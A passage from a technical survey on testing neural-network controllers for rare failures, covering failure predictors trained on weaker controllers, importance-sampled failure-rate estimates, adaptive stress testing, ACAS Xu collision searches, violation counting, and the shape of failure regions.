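The small radius explains only part of this. The largest ball that fits in the cube, with a radius of 0.5, fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten.

Real failure regions need not be balls, though. If failure depends on only two of the ten inputs, the failure region is a disc stretched through the other eight dimensions, and random testing still takes 127 trials on average. The number of trials depends on how many inputs have to take unlucky values at the same time. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) counted 226 failures in 100,000 random starts of a cart-pole with four starting values, and 112 in the same number of starts of a simulated humanoid with 47. The humanoid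 has nearly twelve times as many inputs but still fails about half as often as the cart-pole, so its failure region can't be anything like a small ball.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato and colleagues wanted to find failures in fewer episodes. They tested five controllers in each of two simulations. In the first, the controller had to drive a car round a track described by 12 numbers without hitting a wall. In the second, it had to keep a humanoid standing, and it failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres. To rule out impossible starts, they took the starting poses from recordings of another controller that had stayed upright.

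Training on sharper turns than the test tracks contained cut the car's failure rate about twentyfold, and adding demonstrations to the humanoid's training cut its failure rate about fourfold. After about 275,000 episodes of training with demonstrations, the median humanoid controller failed once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need 330,000 episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

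Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability that the controller will fail from a given initial condition. The controller's own test episodes would contain almost no failures to learn from, so they used records from training, when the controller was weaker and failed more often. They left out the earliest part of training, when it failed very often. The predictor takes the initial condition and the stage of training as inputs. For the humanoid, it also takes the amount of random noise added to the actions during training.

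The tester draws many random initial conditions, 1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid, and uses the predictor to estimate the risk of each. This takes little compute because it requires no episodes. The tester then runs one episode from the initial condition with the highest predicted risk, and repeats the process with new candidates until the controller fails. Drawing new candidates each time keeps the tester from repeatedly trying one initial condition whose predicted risk is wrongly high.

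The table gives the median number of episodes to the first failure, with the range over the five controllers in brackets.

| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying failures from training | no gain | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

Replaying old failures is an alternative that takes less effort, but a controller may have learned to handle those cases. This happened with one of the humanoid controllers, so the tester had to use random testing instead. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks belonged to the test distribution, and none of them caused a crash.

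The predictor also shortened the search, from 2.7 hours to about 6 minutes for the car and from 77 hours to 76 minutes for the humanoid, including the time spent training the predictor. Rating ten times as many candidates per episode further reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, to 3 for the car and 11 for the humanoid.

### Whether weak and strong controllers fail alike

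The method assumes that weak and strong controllers fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that splits into two factors,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ describes how hard the initial condition $x$ is and $h$ how weak the controller $\theta$ is. If a weak controller fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its records contain 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn $g$. Errors in $h$ do no harm to the search, since they change every candidate's rating by the same factor and leave the ranking as it was. If the final controller's failures look nothing like the earlier ones, the method doesn't work.

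Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained networks to brake a car before an obstacle and independently tested the predictor on them. In a simple version of the task, random testing needed an average of 10,738 episodes to find a failure, and the predictor needed 6. With a slippery patch on the road, the averages were 22,252 and 36. But the predictor's quality varied a lot between training runs. Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute this to controllers getting worse as well as better during training, which can make earlier failures a poor guide to those of the final controller.

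They also fitted a probability distribution to the recorded failures and drew new tests from it. This took 4 episodes on average to find a failure in the harder task but 3,991 in the simpler one, probably because the recorded failures in the simpler task were far from the final controller's. Alternating between this distribution and the predictor took 5 episodes in the harder task and 3 in the simpler one.

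In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption more directly by running the final controller again on starts recorded during training. In a parking task and a humanoid task, about 60% of the recorded failures now succeeded. On a simulated road, nearly 40% did. Some starts that had succeeded during training now failed, including 406 in the humanoid task. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since each start got only one new run.

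Despite this, the assumption may still be useful, because a predictor only has to identify the kinds of start that are hard, not the individual starts that will fail. A plain classifier trained on the old records, much like that of Uesato and colleagues, still ranked the final controllers' failures roughly two to four times as well as chance, so the assumption seems to hold in part. These controllers failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of runs, so the test doesn't show how well the assumption holds when failures are as rare as one in 110,000.

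Xu and colleagues improved on the classifier with a world model, a network that predicts an episode step by step. The model predicts several episodes from each candidate start and rates the start by how often those predicted episodes end in failure. The search then took a median of 1.5 to 12.5 simulator runs to find a failure, depending on the task and the search method. Random testing would need about 70 runs at a failure rate of 1.4% and only 8 at 12.8%, so the search could save far fewer runs than in the 2018 experiments.

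### Estimating the failure rate without bias

A search that favours dangerous starts finds too many failures to give the failure rate directly. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which gives each failure less weight if the search was more likely to pick its starting point. If $p_X$ is the normal distribution of starts and $q$ the distribution that the tester samples from, the estimate after $n$ episodes is

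$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\, c(X_t, Z_t),$$

where $c$ is the failure indicator and $Z_t$ the chance events in episode $t$. On average, the $q$ in the denominator cancels the tester's preference for certain starts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat P] = \int q(x)\,\frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x)\,dx = \int p_X(x)\,f_*(x)\,dx = p.$$

Here $f_*(x)$ is the true probability of failure from start $x$. The estimate is unbiased for any $q$ that is above zero wherever the controller can fail. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its average.

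The tester draws a start $x$ from the usual distribution and accepts it with a probability based on its predicted risk $f(x)$. Uesato and colleagues prove that using $\sqrt{f(x)}$ as that probability gives the least noise if the predictor is right.

Suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail 10% of the time, while the rest fail once in 100,000 runs. The true failure rate is then 0.101%. If a tester accepts every hard start and 1% of the easy ones, about half of the episodes begin from hard starts. About 5% of episodes then fail, instead of 0.1%. To correct for the skipped easy starts, the tester counts each failure from an easy start 100 times as much as one from a hard start. After scaling by the overall acceptance rate of 1.99%, the average estimate is again 0.101%.

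Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 on the driving task, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 on the humanoid task. Uesato and colleagues checked the results against 5 million and 20 million random episodes. If the predictor wrongly classifies a starting condition as safe, the tester will rarely run it, so most estimates will be too low, and the occasional one that includes such a failure will be far too high.

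### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for a sequence of disturbances rather than a bad starting state. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the goal as the most likely sequence that ends in failure. At every time step the tester chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind, whose probability density in the current state $s_t$ is $p(x_t \mid s_t)$. The problem is to

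$$\text{maximise } \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the episode ending in failure.}$$

Requiring the sequence to be likely excludes failures that no controller could prevent, such as an oncoming car swerving across the road at the last moment.

Lee and colleagues treat the tester as a reinforcement learner whose reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

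The miss distance $d$ measures how close the episode came to a failure. The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the product above, so maximising the total reward favours likely sequences. If $R_E$ is much larger than $-d$, the learner first looks for any failure and then for a more likely one.

The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. It mostly follows branches that have earned high rewards but sometimes tries a new disturbance. It then finishes the episode with random disturbances and passes the total reward back up the branch. The search doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, because it chooses only the seeds of the random number generator and can return to an earlier state by replaying them.

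Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The prototype is not a neural network, but the search method needs only a simulator. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. The encounters were dangerous from the start, so 18% isn't a failure rate. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions. When the search finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the encounter is safe or the search missed a near collision.

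The miss distance matters a great deal at this stage because it measures how close the search is to a failure. Lee and colleagues allow a tester who has only a yes-or-no result to replace it with a large constant penalty, but finding the first failure, the hardest part of the job, is then something like random testing.

Julian and colleagues applied the method to their taxiing network. Searching over every pixel at every step would be impractical, so a verification program computed the small image change that turned the rudder most, and the tree search chose only its size and direction. When each pixel could change by up to 3.5% of the brightness range, the search found changes that steered the aircraft off the taxiway. Random changes of the same maximum size never moved it more than 5 metres from the centreline, half the distance that counted as a failure. The verification program needs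 the network's weights, so only the simulator was a black box.

Other learning algorithms can replace the tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently. In the taxiing experiment, it took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 for tree search, but it handled a larger choice of disturbances better. The method is still used, for example in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

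Adaptive stress testing and a boundary attack can search for the same failure. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood of a fixed-length sequence is a constant minus $\sum_t x_t^2 / (2\sigma^2)$. The most likely failing sequence is therefore the one closest to zero in Euclidean distance, which is what a boundary attack searches for when the nominal input is an undisturbed run.

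### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, spreads tests evenly but begins with the inputs that look hardest to a person who knows the task. In the cart-pole, these are initial states with the position, velocity, angle and angular velocity all at the limits of the tested range. The method uses neither training records nor a miss distance.

The method picks a random starting point and then builds each new test one input at a time:

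1. For each input, it sorts the values already tested and finds the largest gap. A gap between two tested values counts at half its width, and a gap at the edge of the range at its full width.
2. It takes the input with the largest gap relative to its range and picks a value close to the middle of the gap, or close to the edge of the range if the gap is there.
3. It keeps only the earlier tests whose value for that input is near the new one. With $k$ earlier tests and $M$ inputs, it keeps roughly the nearest $k^{-1/M}$ of them.
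4. It repeats this with the remaining inputs until the new test is complete.

Suppose an input runs from 0 to 1 and the tested values are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 counts as 0.2, half its width, while the gap from 0.7 to the edge counts as 0.3, its full width. The next value is therefore close to 1, and the one after that is close to 0.5. This rule puts values near the edges early in the list. If the hardest cases lie in the middle of the range, a final step swaps the middle and the edges. The method doesn't use the results of earlier tests, so a tester can generate the whole list in advance and run the tests in parallel.

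Lin and colleagues compared it with random testing and four other methods on controllers that failed in fewer than 0.5% of random tests. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Inputs | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 63 | 492 | 658 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 70 | 533 | 567 |
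| Mountain car | 2 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

The method needs 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing to find a first failure, but these figures are imprecise because they rely on averages over 20 repetitions. For the humanoid, random testing averaged 1,261 tests over those repetitions, but a separate run of 100,000 random tests found 112 failures, or one per 893 tests. Using that figure would shrink the reduction from 58% to about 41%. The method's lead over two of the other methods on the humanoid was also not statistically significant.

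Most of the other methods use the controller's reward to guide their search. Every successful cart-pole run earns exactly 500, so the reward doesn't show which successes were narrow, and random testing beat all four. In the mountain car task, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, low rewards surround the failures, and a method called MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. Prior Random Testing did worse there because the failures were not quite in the middle of the range, where Lin and colleagues had expected them. Blocks of failures did lie near the expected edges on the cart-pole and the lander.

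Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found that random testing works well on simple tasks, while guided search matters more on complex ones. They rated MDPFuzz best overall, based on how many failures it found. A boundary attack needs only one failure to start, so a better measure here is how much testing it takes to find the first one.

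### Starting a boundary attack from a found failure

Any of these failures can start a boundary attack, but the tester should first repeat the run, in case the failure was due to chance, and make sure that some controller could have succeeded. Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second, independently trained controller completes the same task. Without this check, the attack may use all its runs tracing the boundary between physically possible and impossible tasks.

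The tester then chooses a nominal input, such as the humanoid's usual standing pose, and runs HopSkipJump from the failing input. Ten rounds take about 2,250 probes under its default rule. With 47 input dimensions, as in Lin and colleagues' humanoid task, 100 probes give an expected cosine of 0.76 between the estimated and true normals to the boundary. Ten rounds should therefore make good progress if the boundary is reasonably smooth.

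If a controller fails once in 110,000 episodes, finding the first failure by random testing would take about 98% of all episodes run. A failure predictor that finds a failure once in 33 episodes would reduce that share to between 1% and 2%.

Search methods choose hard inputs, so the first failure they find may be extreme. The attack then measures how close the failures come to normal operation. Suppose a cart-pole controller fails when all four starting values are at their limits. If the attack can follow the failures inwards to 40% of those values, the controller has a much smaller safety margin than the first failure suggested. If the attack gets stuck at 95%, the weakness may be confined to starting values near the limits. At best, the attack ends at the failure nearest to normal operation in the component of the failure region where it started, but it may stop at a local minimum farther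 out.

Some inputs don't allow such small moves. A parking space is either occupied or free, and a track halfway between two valid tracks may cross itself. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they searched step by step from known failures on a simulated road. The search took 30 to 40 hours because it kept failing to build a valid neighbouring road, while a search that generated new roads took about half an hour. A boundary attack on road shapes would probably have the same difficulty.

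The attack still misses failures in other components, as in the two-disc example, so the distance it reports is only an upper limit. More starting points help if they are really different. On the simulated road, a genetic search that began with recorded failures produced about 37 failing tests out of 50, but 33 were exact copies of old ones. The new failures fell into an average of 1.1 groups of similar behaviour, compared with 4.8 when Xu and colleagues ranked fresh candidates.

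If random testing finds 30 failures, all in components the tester already knows, the $3/N$ bound implies with 95% confidence that the unknown components hold less than about 10% of the failure probability. For the median humanoid controller of Uesato and colleagues, finding 30 failures this way would take 3.3 million episodes, and the failure nearest to the nominal input could still be in an unknown component.

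## How large and how scattered controllers' failure regions are

How much a boundary attack can miss depends on how large the failure region is and how many separate parts it has. Researchers have measured the region's size for several controllers, but there is much less evidence about how many parts it has. The most detailed measurements are of a neural version of ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant that steers unmanned aircraft away from other traffic.

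### The ACAS Xu networks

The original ACAS Xu design looks up its advice in a very large table. A later proposal replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that imitate it and take up about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons.

Once a second, the system selects one of the 45 networks according to the last advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height. The selected network receives five numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four are turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong).

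Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the networks in a closed loop. Each input is an encounter that begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the networks' range. It counts as a failure if the aircraft have a near mid-air collision, meaning they come within 500 feet of each other at the same height.

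The test conditions are favourable. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the drone's sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once. A collision under these conditions is therefore strong evidence of a flaw in the controller, but a proof of safety may not hold for real flights.

### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran start from the collisions and work out which encounters could have led to them:

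1. They divide all possible collision states into small cells. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact because the advisory fixes how the drone turned.
3. They run the networks on these earlier states and keep only the states in which a network would really have issued that advisory.
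4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 from the remaining states. If no states remain, no encounter leads to that cell. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found an encounter that ends in a collision.

A cell contains infinitely many states, so step 3 would never finish. Bak and Tran therefore round each state to a grid before the network receives it, which they call quantization. This changes the controller slightly, so they replay each collision on the original networks. If the collision disappears, they make the grid finer and search again.

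The search runs the networks without inspecting their weights, but it needs equations of motion that it can solve backwards in time, which a tester with a black-box simulator doesn't have.

The search usually found a collision with the original networks in control in less than a minute. In one, a slow drone starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the intruder still hits it. In another, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back. A third collision follows a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The switch happens when the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

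These collisions are physically avoidable. Even at 100 feet per second, the lowest speed allowed, a drone has at least 46 seconds before the fastest intruder can reach it. A strong turn takes it about 1,900 feet off course in the first 30 seconds.

### How rare the collisions are

To compare the search with random testing, Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters and repeated this 100 times. They drew the directions, headings and speeds uniformly from the whole operating range, which covered drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. They did this both for aircraft that stay at the same height and for aircraft whose vertical separation shrinks to zero after 25 to 160 seconds.

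| Encounters | Average collisions per 1.5 million | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 17.07 | 1 in 88,000 |
| Changing vertical separation | 0.07 | 1 in 21 million |

When the separation changes, the aircraft collide only if they are close together at the moment they reach the same height. That timing has to be right to within about a second out of a possible 135 seconds, which alone would make collisions about a hundred times rarer. The rate in the second row is also imprecise, since it comes from about seven collisions in 150 million encounters.

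By both measures the failure region is very small, but most random encounters were never dangerous. Simple geometry implies that about 3,850 of 1.5 million level encounters would bring the aircraft within 500 feet of each other if neither turned. The networks prevent roughly 99% of these collisions, which still leaves about one collision for every 200 dangerous encounters. An earlier study that Bak and Tran cite sampled encounters from models of real manoeuvres and included sensor errors. It found a collision probability of about one in 10,000, nearly nine times the rate for uniform level encounters.

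The random collisions were also much alike. In the level encounters, the drone was slow, averaging 133 feet per second, and the intruder was fast, averaging 998. The paper's text reverses "slow" and "fast", but its numbers are clear. The backward search found collisions at very different speeds.

| Most extreme collision, in feet per second | 150 million random encounters | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
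| Slowest intruder | 927.6 (level encounters) | 390.1 |
| Fastest drone, level | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Fastest drone, changing separation | 343.0 | 964.1 |

The minimum of 927.6 is doubtful. With that minimum, a mean of 997.8 and an upper limit of 1,200, the standard deviation could be at most 119, but Bak and Tran report 147.5. The drone speeds do not have this problem.

The random simulations produced about 1,700 level collisions, none with a drone faster than 500 feet per second. Speeds above 500 cover nearly two thirds of the drone's range, but by the $3/N$ rule, collisions at those speeds make up less than about 0.2% of the failure probability. The backward search shows that they do exist. The failure region therefore has a main part at low drone speeds and very thin parts elsewhere, which random testing would be unlikely to find.

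There may be no failures at the highest drone speeds. Bak and Tran proved that the quantized version never has a collision at drone speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof used a grid with steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and checked 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, where a finer search found a collision in the original networks at 964.1 feet per second.

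The proof doesn't cover the original networks, which receive unrounded numbers. It also checks the distance only once a second, and two fast aircraft can pass through a circle 1,000 feet wide in less than a second.

The result also depends on how the aircraft may move. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that networks inspired by ACAS X are safe in a closed loop when the aircraft dynamics stay within certain bounds, but found that looser bounds could allow unsafe encounters.

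Bak and Tran's results are good evidence that the failure region is small, but they don't show whether it is connected. The collisions at 133 and 964 feet per second could belong to separate parts of the region, or a thin band of failures could join them. The backward search could in principle list every failing encounter of the quantized version, which would show whether that version's failure region is connected, but the search stops once it finds a collision.

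### Counting unsafe inputs for a single decision

Most studies of the ACAS Xu networks examine one decision at a time, checking a property that consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the scores. Property $\phi_2$ applies when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone, and requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score. Low scores are good, so a network violates the property when it ranks "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five advisories.

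An ordinary verifier reports only whether a violation exists. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, instead ask what share of the inputs violate the property:

$$V = \frac{\text{number of inputs that violate the property}}{\text{number of inputs that the property covers}}.$$

Rounding inputs to a fixed number of decimals makes them countable. The violation rate $V$ is then the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the property's range violates the property.

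Their exact method starts with a box that contains all the inputs. It uses a verifier to check whether any input in the box violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If the box contains both kinds, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. It stops when every remaining box contains either only violations or none, then adds up the inputs in the boxes of violations. In a small example with two inputs, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, it counted 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs, or 87.7%.

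Exact counting gets slow very quickly, and none of the ACAS Xu counts finished within 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues therefore developed a randomised version, CountingProVe. It samples some violations, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After $s$ cuts the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of the box kept at cut $i$ and $V_\ell$ the violation rate in the final box, the estimate is

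$$\hat V = 2^{s-\beta}\, V_\ell \prod_{i=1}^{s} \alpha_i,$$

where $\beta$ is a small safety margin.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are violations, and one cut puts 700 of them on the left and 300 on the right. Without the margin, the estimate is 1.4% if the method keeps the left side and 0.6% if it keeps the right. These average to the true rate of 1%, as they would for any other cut. A poor cut makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

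With the margin, the average estimate is $2^{-\beta}V$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, then gives

$$P(\hat V > V) < 2^{-\beta}.$$

Marzari and colleagues repeat the procedure $t$ times and keep the lowest estimate, which exceeds the true violation rate only if all $t$ estimates do. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, the chance of this is below $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%, so the lowest estimate is a lower bound on the violation rate with 99% confidence. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound.

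Network 2_7 had the highest lower bound for $\phi_2$, 2.35%, and an upper bound of 5.22%. The system uses this network after a weak left turn when 60 seconds remain until the aircraft are at the same height. Lower bounds for the other 33 networks in the comparison ranged from 0 to 2.11%.

The true rates are probably close to the lower bounds. None of the 45 networks violates another property, $\phi_3$, but the upper bounds for the five networks that Marzari and colleagues list were between 2.26% and 2.88%. Later results for $\phi_2$ also suggest this. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) repeatedly split the input box and calculate the range of possible scores in each part. The resulting bounds are certain to hold and get tighter the longer the program runs. They compare these bounds with exact rates from another tool that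 took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network.

| Network | CountingProVe, 99% confidence | Certain bounds after one hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2_7 | 2.35–5.22% | – | – |
| 4_3 | 1.30–3.61% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4_9 | 0.10–2.61% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5_8 | 1.96–4.65% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% |

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also bounds violation probabilities for the ACAS Xu networks, but it counts a violation of the second property when "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. That is the opposite condition, so its bounds apply to a different failure region.

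The rate of 2.35% is far larger than one collision in 88,000 encounters, but it covers a much smaller set of inputs. Property $\phi_2$ applies only if the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 or more. These limits leave about 0.02% of the network's operating range. Violations of $\phi_2$ therefore fill at least about one part in 215,000 of the whole range. Violations of other properties could add to this.

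### Why a wrong advisory is not yet a collision

A violation of $\phi_2$ doesn't determine which advisory the system gives, because the system acts on the lowest score and the property restricts only the highest. A network that violates $\phi_2$ will order some turn, which may be safe, although *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that an incorrect advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder and cause a near mid-air collision.

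There is also time to correct a bad turn. At a distance of 55,948 feet and the highest closing speed that $\phi_2$ allows, the aircraft would take about 44 seconds to meet, and the system makes a new decision every second. Some of the violating inputs may never occur in a real encounter, because earlier advisories would have steered the drone elsewhere.

Bak and Tran's proof supports this. All the drone speeds in $\phi_2$ lie between 1,145 and 1,200 feet per second, inside the range where the quantized version has no collisions. So for that version, under the conditions of the proof, none of the violations leads to a collision.

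Collisions can also happen without a property violation. Property $\phi_3$ requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. All 45 networks satisfy it for every input it covers, yet the system still has collisions. A sequence of individually reasonable turns can lead to a collision, as can a turn that comes too late or goes the wrong way.

A boundary attack on single decisions could find $\phi_2$ violations quickly, since about one in 40 random inputs from the right range is a violation, but we could infer little about collisions from its results. An attack that used collisions as the criterion would have to start from a collision, and random testing would need about 88,000 level encounters on average to find one.

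### Blocks and points in reinforcement-learning controllers

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which imitate a table, the controllers that Lin and colleagues tested were trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues developed Prior Random Testing to find first failures quickly, and they also mapped these controllers' failures. Each test input is the initial condition of an episode, which they drew uniformly from a fixed range for the failure counts below.

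| Task | What varies | Range | Failures per 100,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | position, velocity, angle, angular velocity | ±0.9, ±0.3, ±3°, ±2° per second | 226 |
| Lunar lander | initial push in two directions | ±1,500 each | 164 |
| Mountain car | position, velocity | −1 to 0, ±0.05 | 56 |
| Humanoid | 47 deviations from the standing pose | ±0.01 each | 112 |

These rates, between 0.06% and 0.23%, can't show that controllers' failure regions are usually small. Lin and colleagues kept retraining each controller until it failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 tests, so they selected for small failure regions. They also checked that other controllers could solve the hardest starts, so the failures are due to the controllers rather than to impossible tasks.

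To study the shape of the failure regions, they trained nine controllers, three for each of the first three tasks, using eight training algorithms in all. They ran up to 100,000 tests on each task and plotted which starts led to failure. They left out the humanoid because its input space is too large to cover. Testing even two values per input would require $2^{47}$ combinations, or about 140 trillion.

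Lin and colleagues describe two patterns of failure. Some failures form dense blocks near the starts they had expected to be hardest, such as the limits of the range for the cart-pole and the lander. Blocks appeared in similar places with different training algorithms, so their location seems to depend more on the task than on the algorithm. Other failures are single points scattered through parts of the range where nearly every other test succeeds.

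The blocks near the limits probably continue outside the tested range. A cart that starts at −0.9 with an unfavourable velocity may fail, and one starting closer to the end of the track at −2.4 has even less room to recover. If the failures continue without a gap, they form a protruding region, which a boundary attack could enter from an unrecoverable start.

In the mountain car task, the failures looked more like an isolated cluster, centered around position −0.3 and zero velocity, well inside the range, and surrounded by low-scoring successes. The plot shows both inputs, so no hidden dimension could connect the cluster to anything else. But the map showing the surrounding successes used only 10,000 random tests. At a failure rate of 56 in 100,000, it should contain about six failures, which is very little evidence for the shape of a region.

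The humanoid's failures also seemed to cluster, in two opposite corners of a plot. But Lin and colleagues chose that plot from all 1,081 pairs of inputs because its failures were the most tightly clustered. With that many pairs, some pair would look clustered by chance even if the failures had no pattern.

### Scattered points can belong to one region

The point-shaped failures come closest in this study to evidence of isolated failures, but sample points can't show that the failure region is disconnected. The failures may be too far apart for the tests to reveal what lies between them.

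Suppose the inputs fill a square and the only failures form a curved strip from one side to the other, about as long as the square is wide. If the strip's width is 0.01% of the square's, 100,000 random tests hit it about ten times. A plot of the results shows about ten failures, roughly a tenth of the square's width apart, among thousands of successes. The failures look isolated, although they all belong to one connected strip.

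Connections between failures are even harder to see in four dimensions. A sheet of failures that cuts through the cart-pole's input space, with a thickness of 0.01% of the range, would also produce about ten failures in 100,000 tests. Depending on the sheet's orientation, a plot of two of the four inputs could show these failures scattered over the whole square, without even a line to suggest that they are connected.

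Plots can also make separate failure regions look like one. Two groups of failures may differ only in an input that the plot leaves out, or a dense block may contain thin layers of successes that divide it into several parts.

If a tester runs many starts along the straight line between two failures and all of them fail, the two failures probably belong to the same region. A success on the line doesn't prove that they belong to separate regions, since a curved path of failures may still connect them. To prove that a failure is isolated, the tester must show that an unbroken surface of successes surrounds it. No finite number of tests can show this without assumptions about what happens between the tested starts.

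Studies that enumerate failures exactly come closer to measuring how scattered failure regions are, but their counts are also easy to misread. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyses networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. For six of them, it reports between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. Each is a piece of the input space on which the network is linear, and neighbouring pieces can touch, so a single connected failure region could easily consist of thousands of them.

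The positions of some failures suggest that their regions are thin. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) found many unsafe inputs where a network switches between two advisories, such as climbing and descending. In one case, the border between the two advisories had to pass exactly through a single point to be safe, and the network's border was slightly off. Failures like this may be slivers along the border, either separate or joined in one long strip.

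*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) states that failures in reinforcement learning often arise from "structured regions rather than isolated states". The blocks that Lin and colleagues found fit this description. But the statement comes from a discussion of methods that look for single unsafe actions, so it is weaker evidence about whole episodes.

For single decisions, the exact method of Marzari and colleagues could in principle show how many separate parts the failure region has. It lists boxes that contain only violations, and joining the boxes that touch would give the number of parts, up to the chosen rounding. The published results give only the violations' total share of the input space. CountingProVe can't be used this way because it discards most of the input space.

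Another approach starts from one known violation and follows the failure region outwards. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for networks that certify which states are safe. Its algorithm moves from one linear piece of the network to the next and returns every piece that intersects the connected component containing the starting point. This should also work for single-decision failures of a small controller, though no published study seems to have tried it. Mapping failures over whole episodes would be much harder, because their outcome also depends on the nonlinear physics between decisions.

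## The error regions of image classifiers

Researchers have studied the shape of failure regions for longer in image classifiers than in controllers. Experiments have found that a classifier's errors lie in broad, mostly connected regions that pass close to almost every image, rather than in the tiny scattered pockets researchers first guessed in 2013.

### The pocket picture

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a barely visible change could make a network misclassify almost any image. The changed images became known as adversarial examples. Random changes rarely have this effect, so the researchers suggested that errors form "pockets" of very low probability. To explain why an attacker can still find an error near almost every image, they compared errors to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie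 arbitrarily close to every point on it.

If this were true, a boundary attack would hardly work, because each walk would be confined to the pocket where it began. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the comparison lacks a mechanism. It is unclear why training would produce anything like a rule that treats rational numbers differently from all others, even though such a rule is easy to write down.

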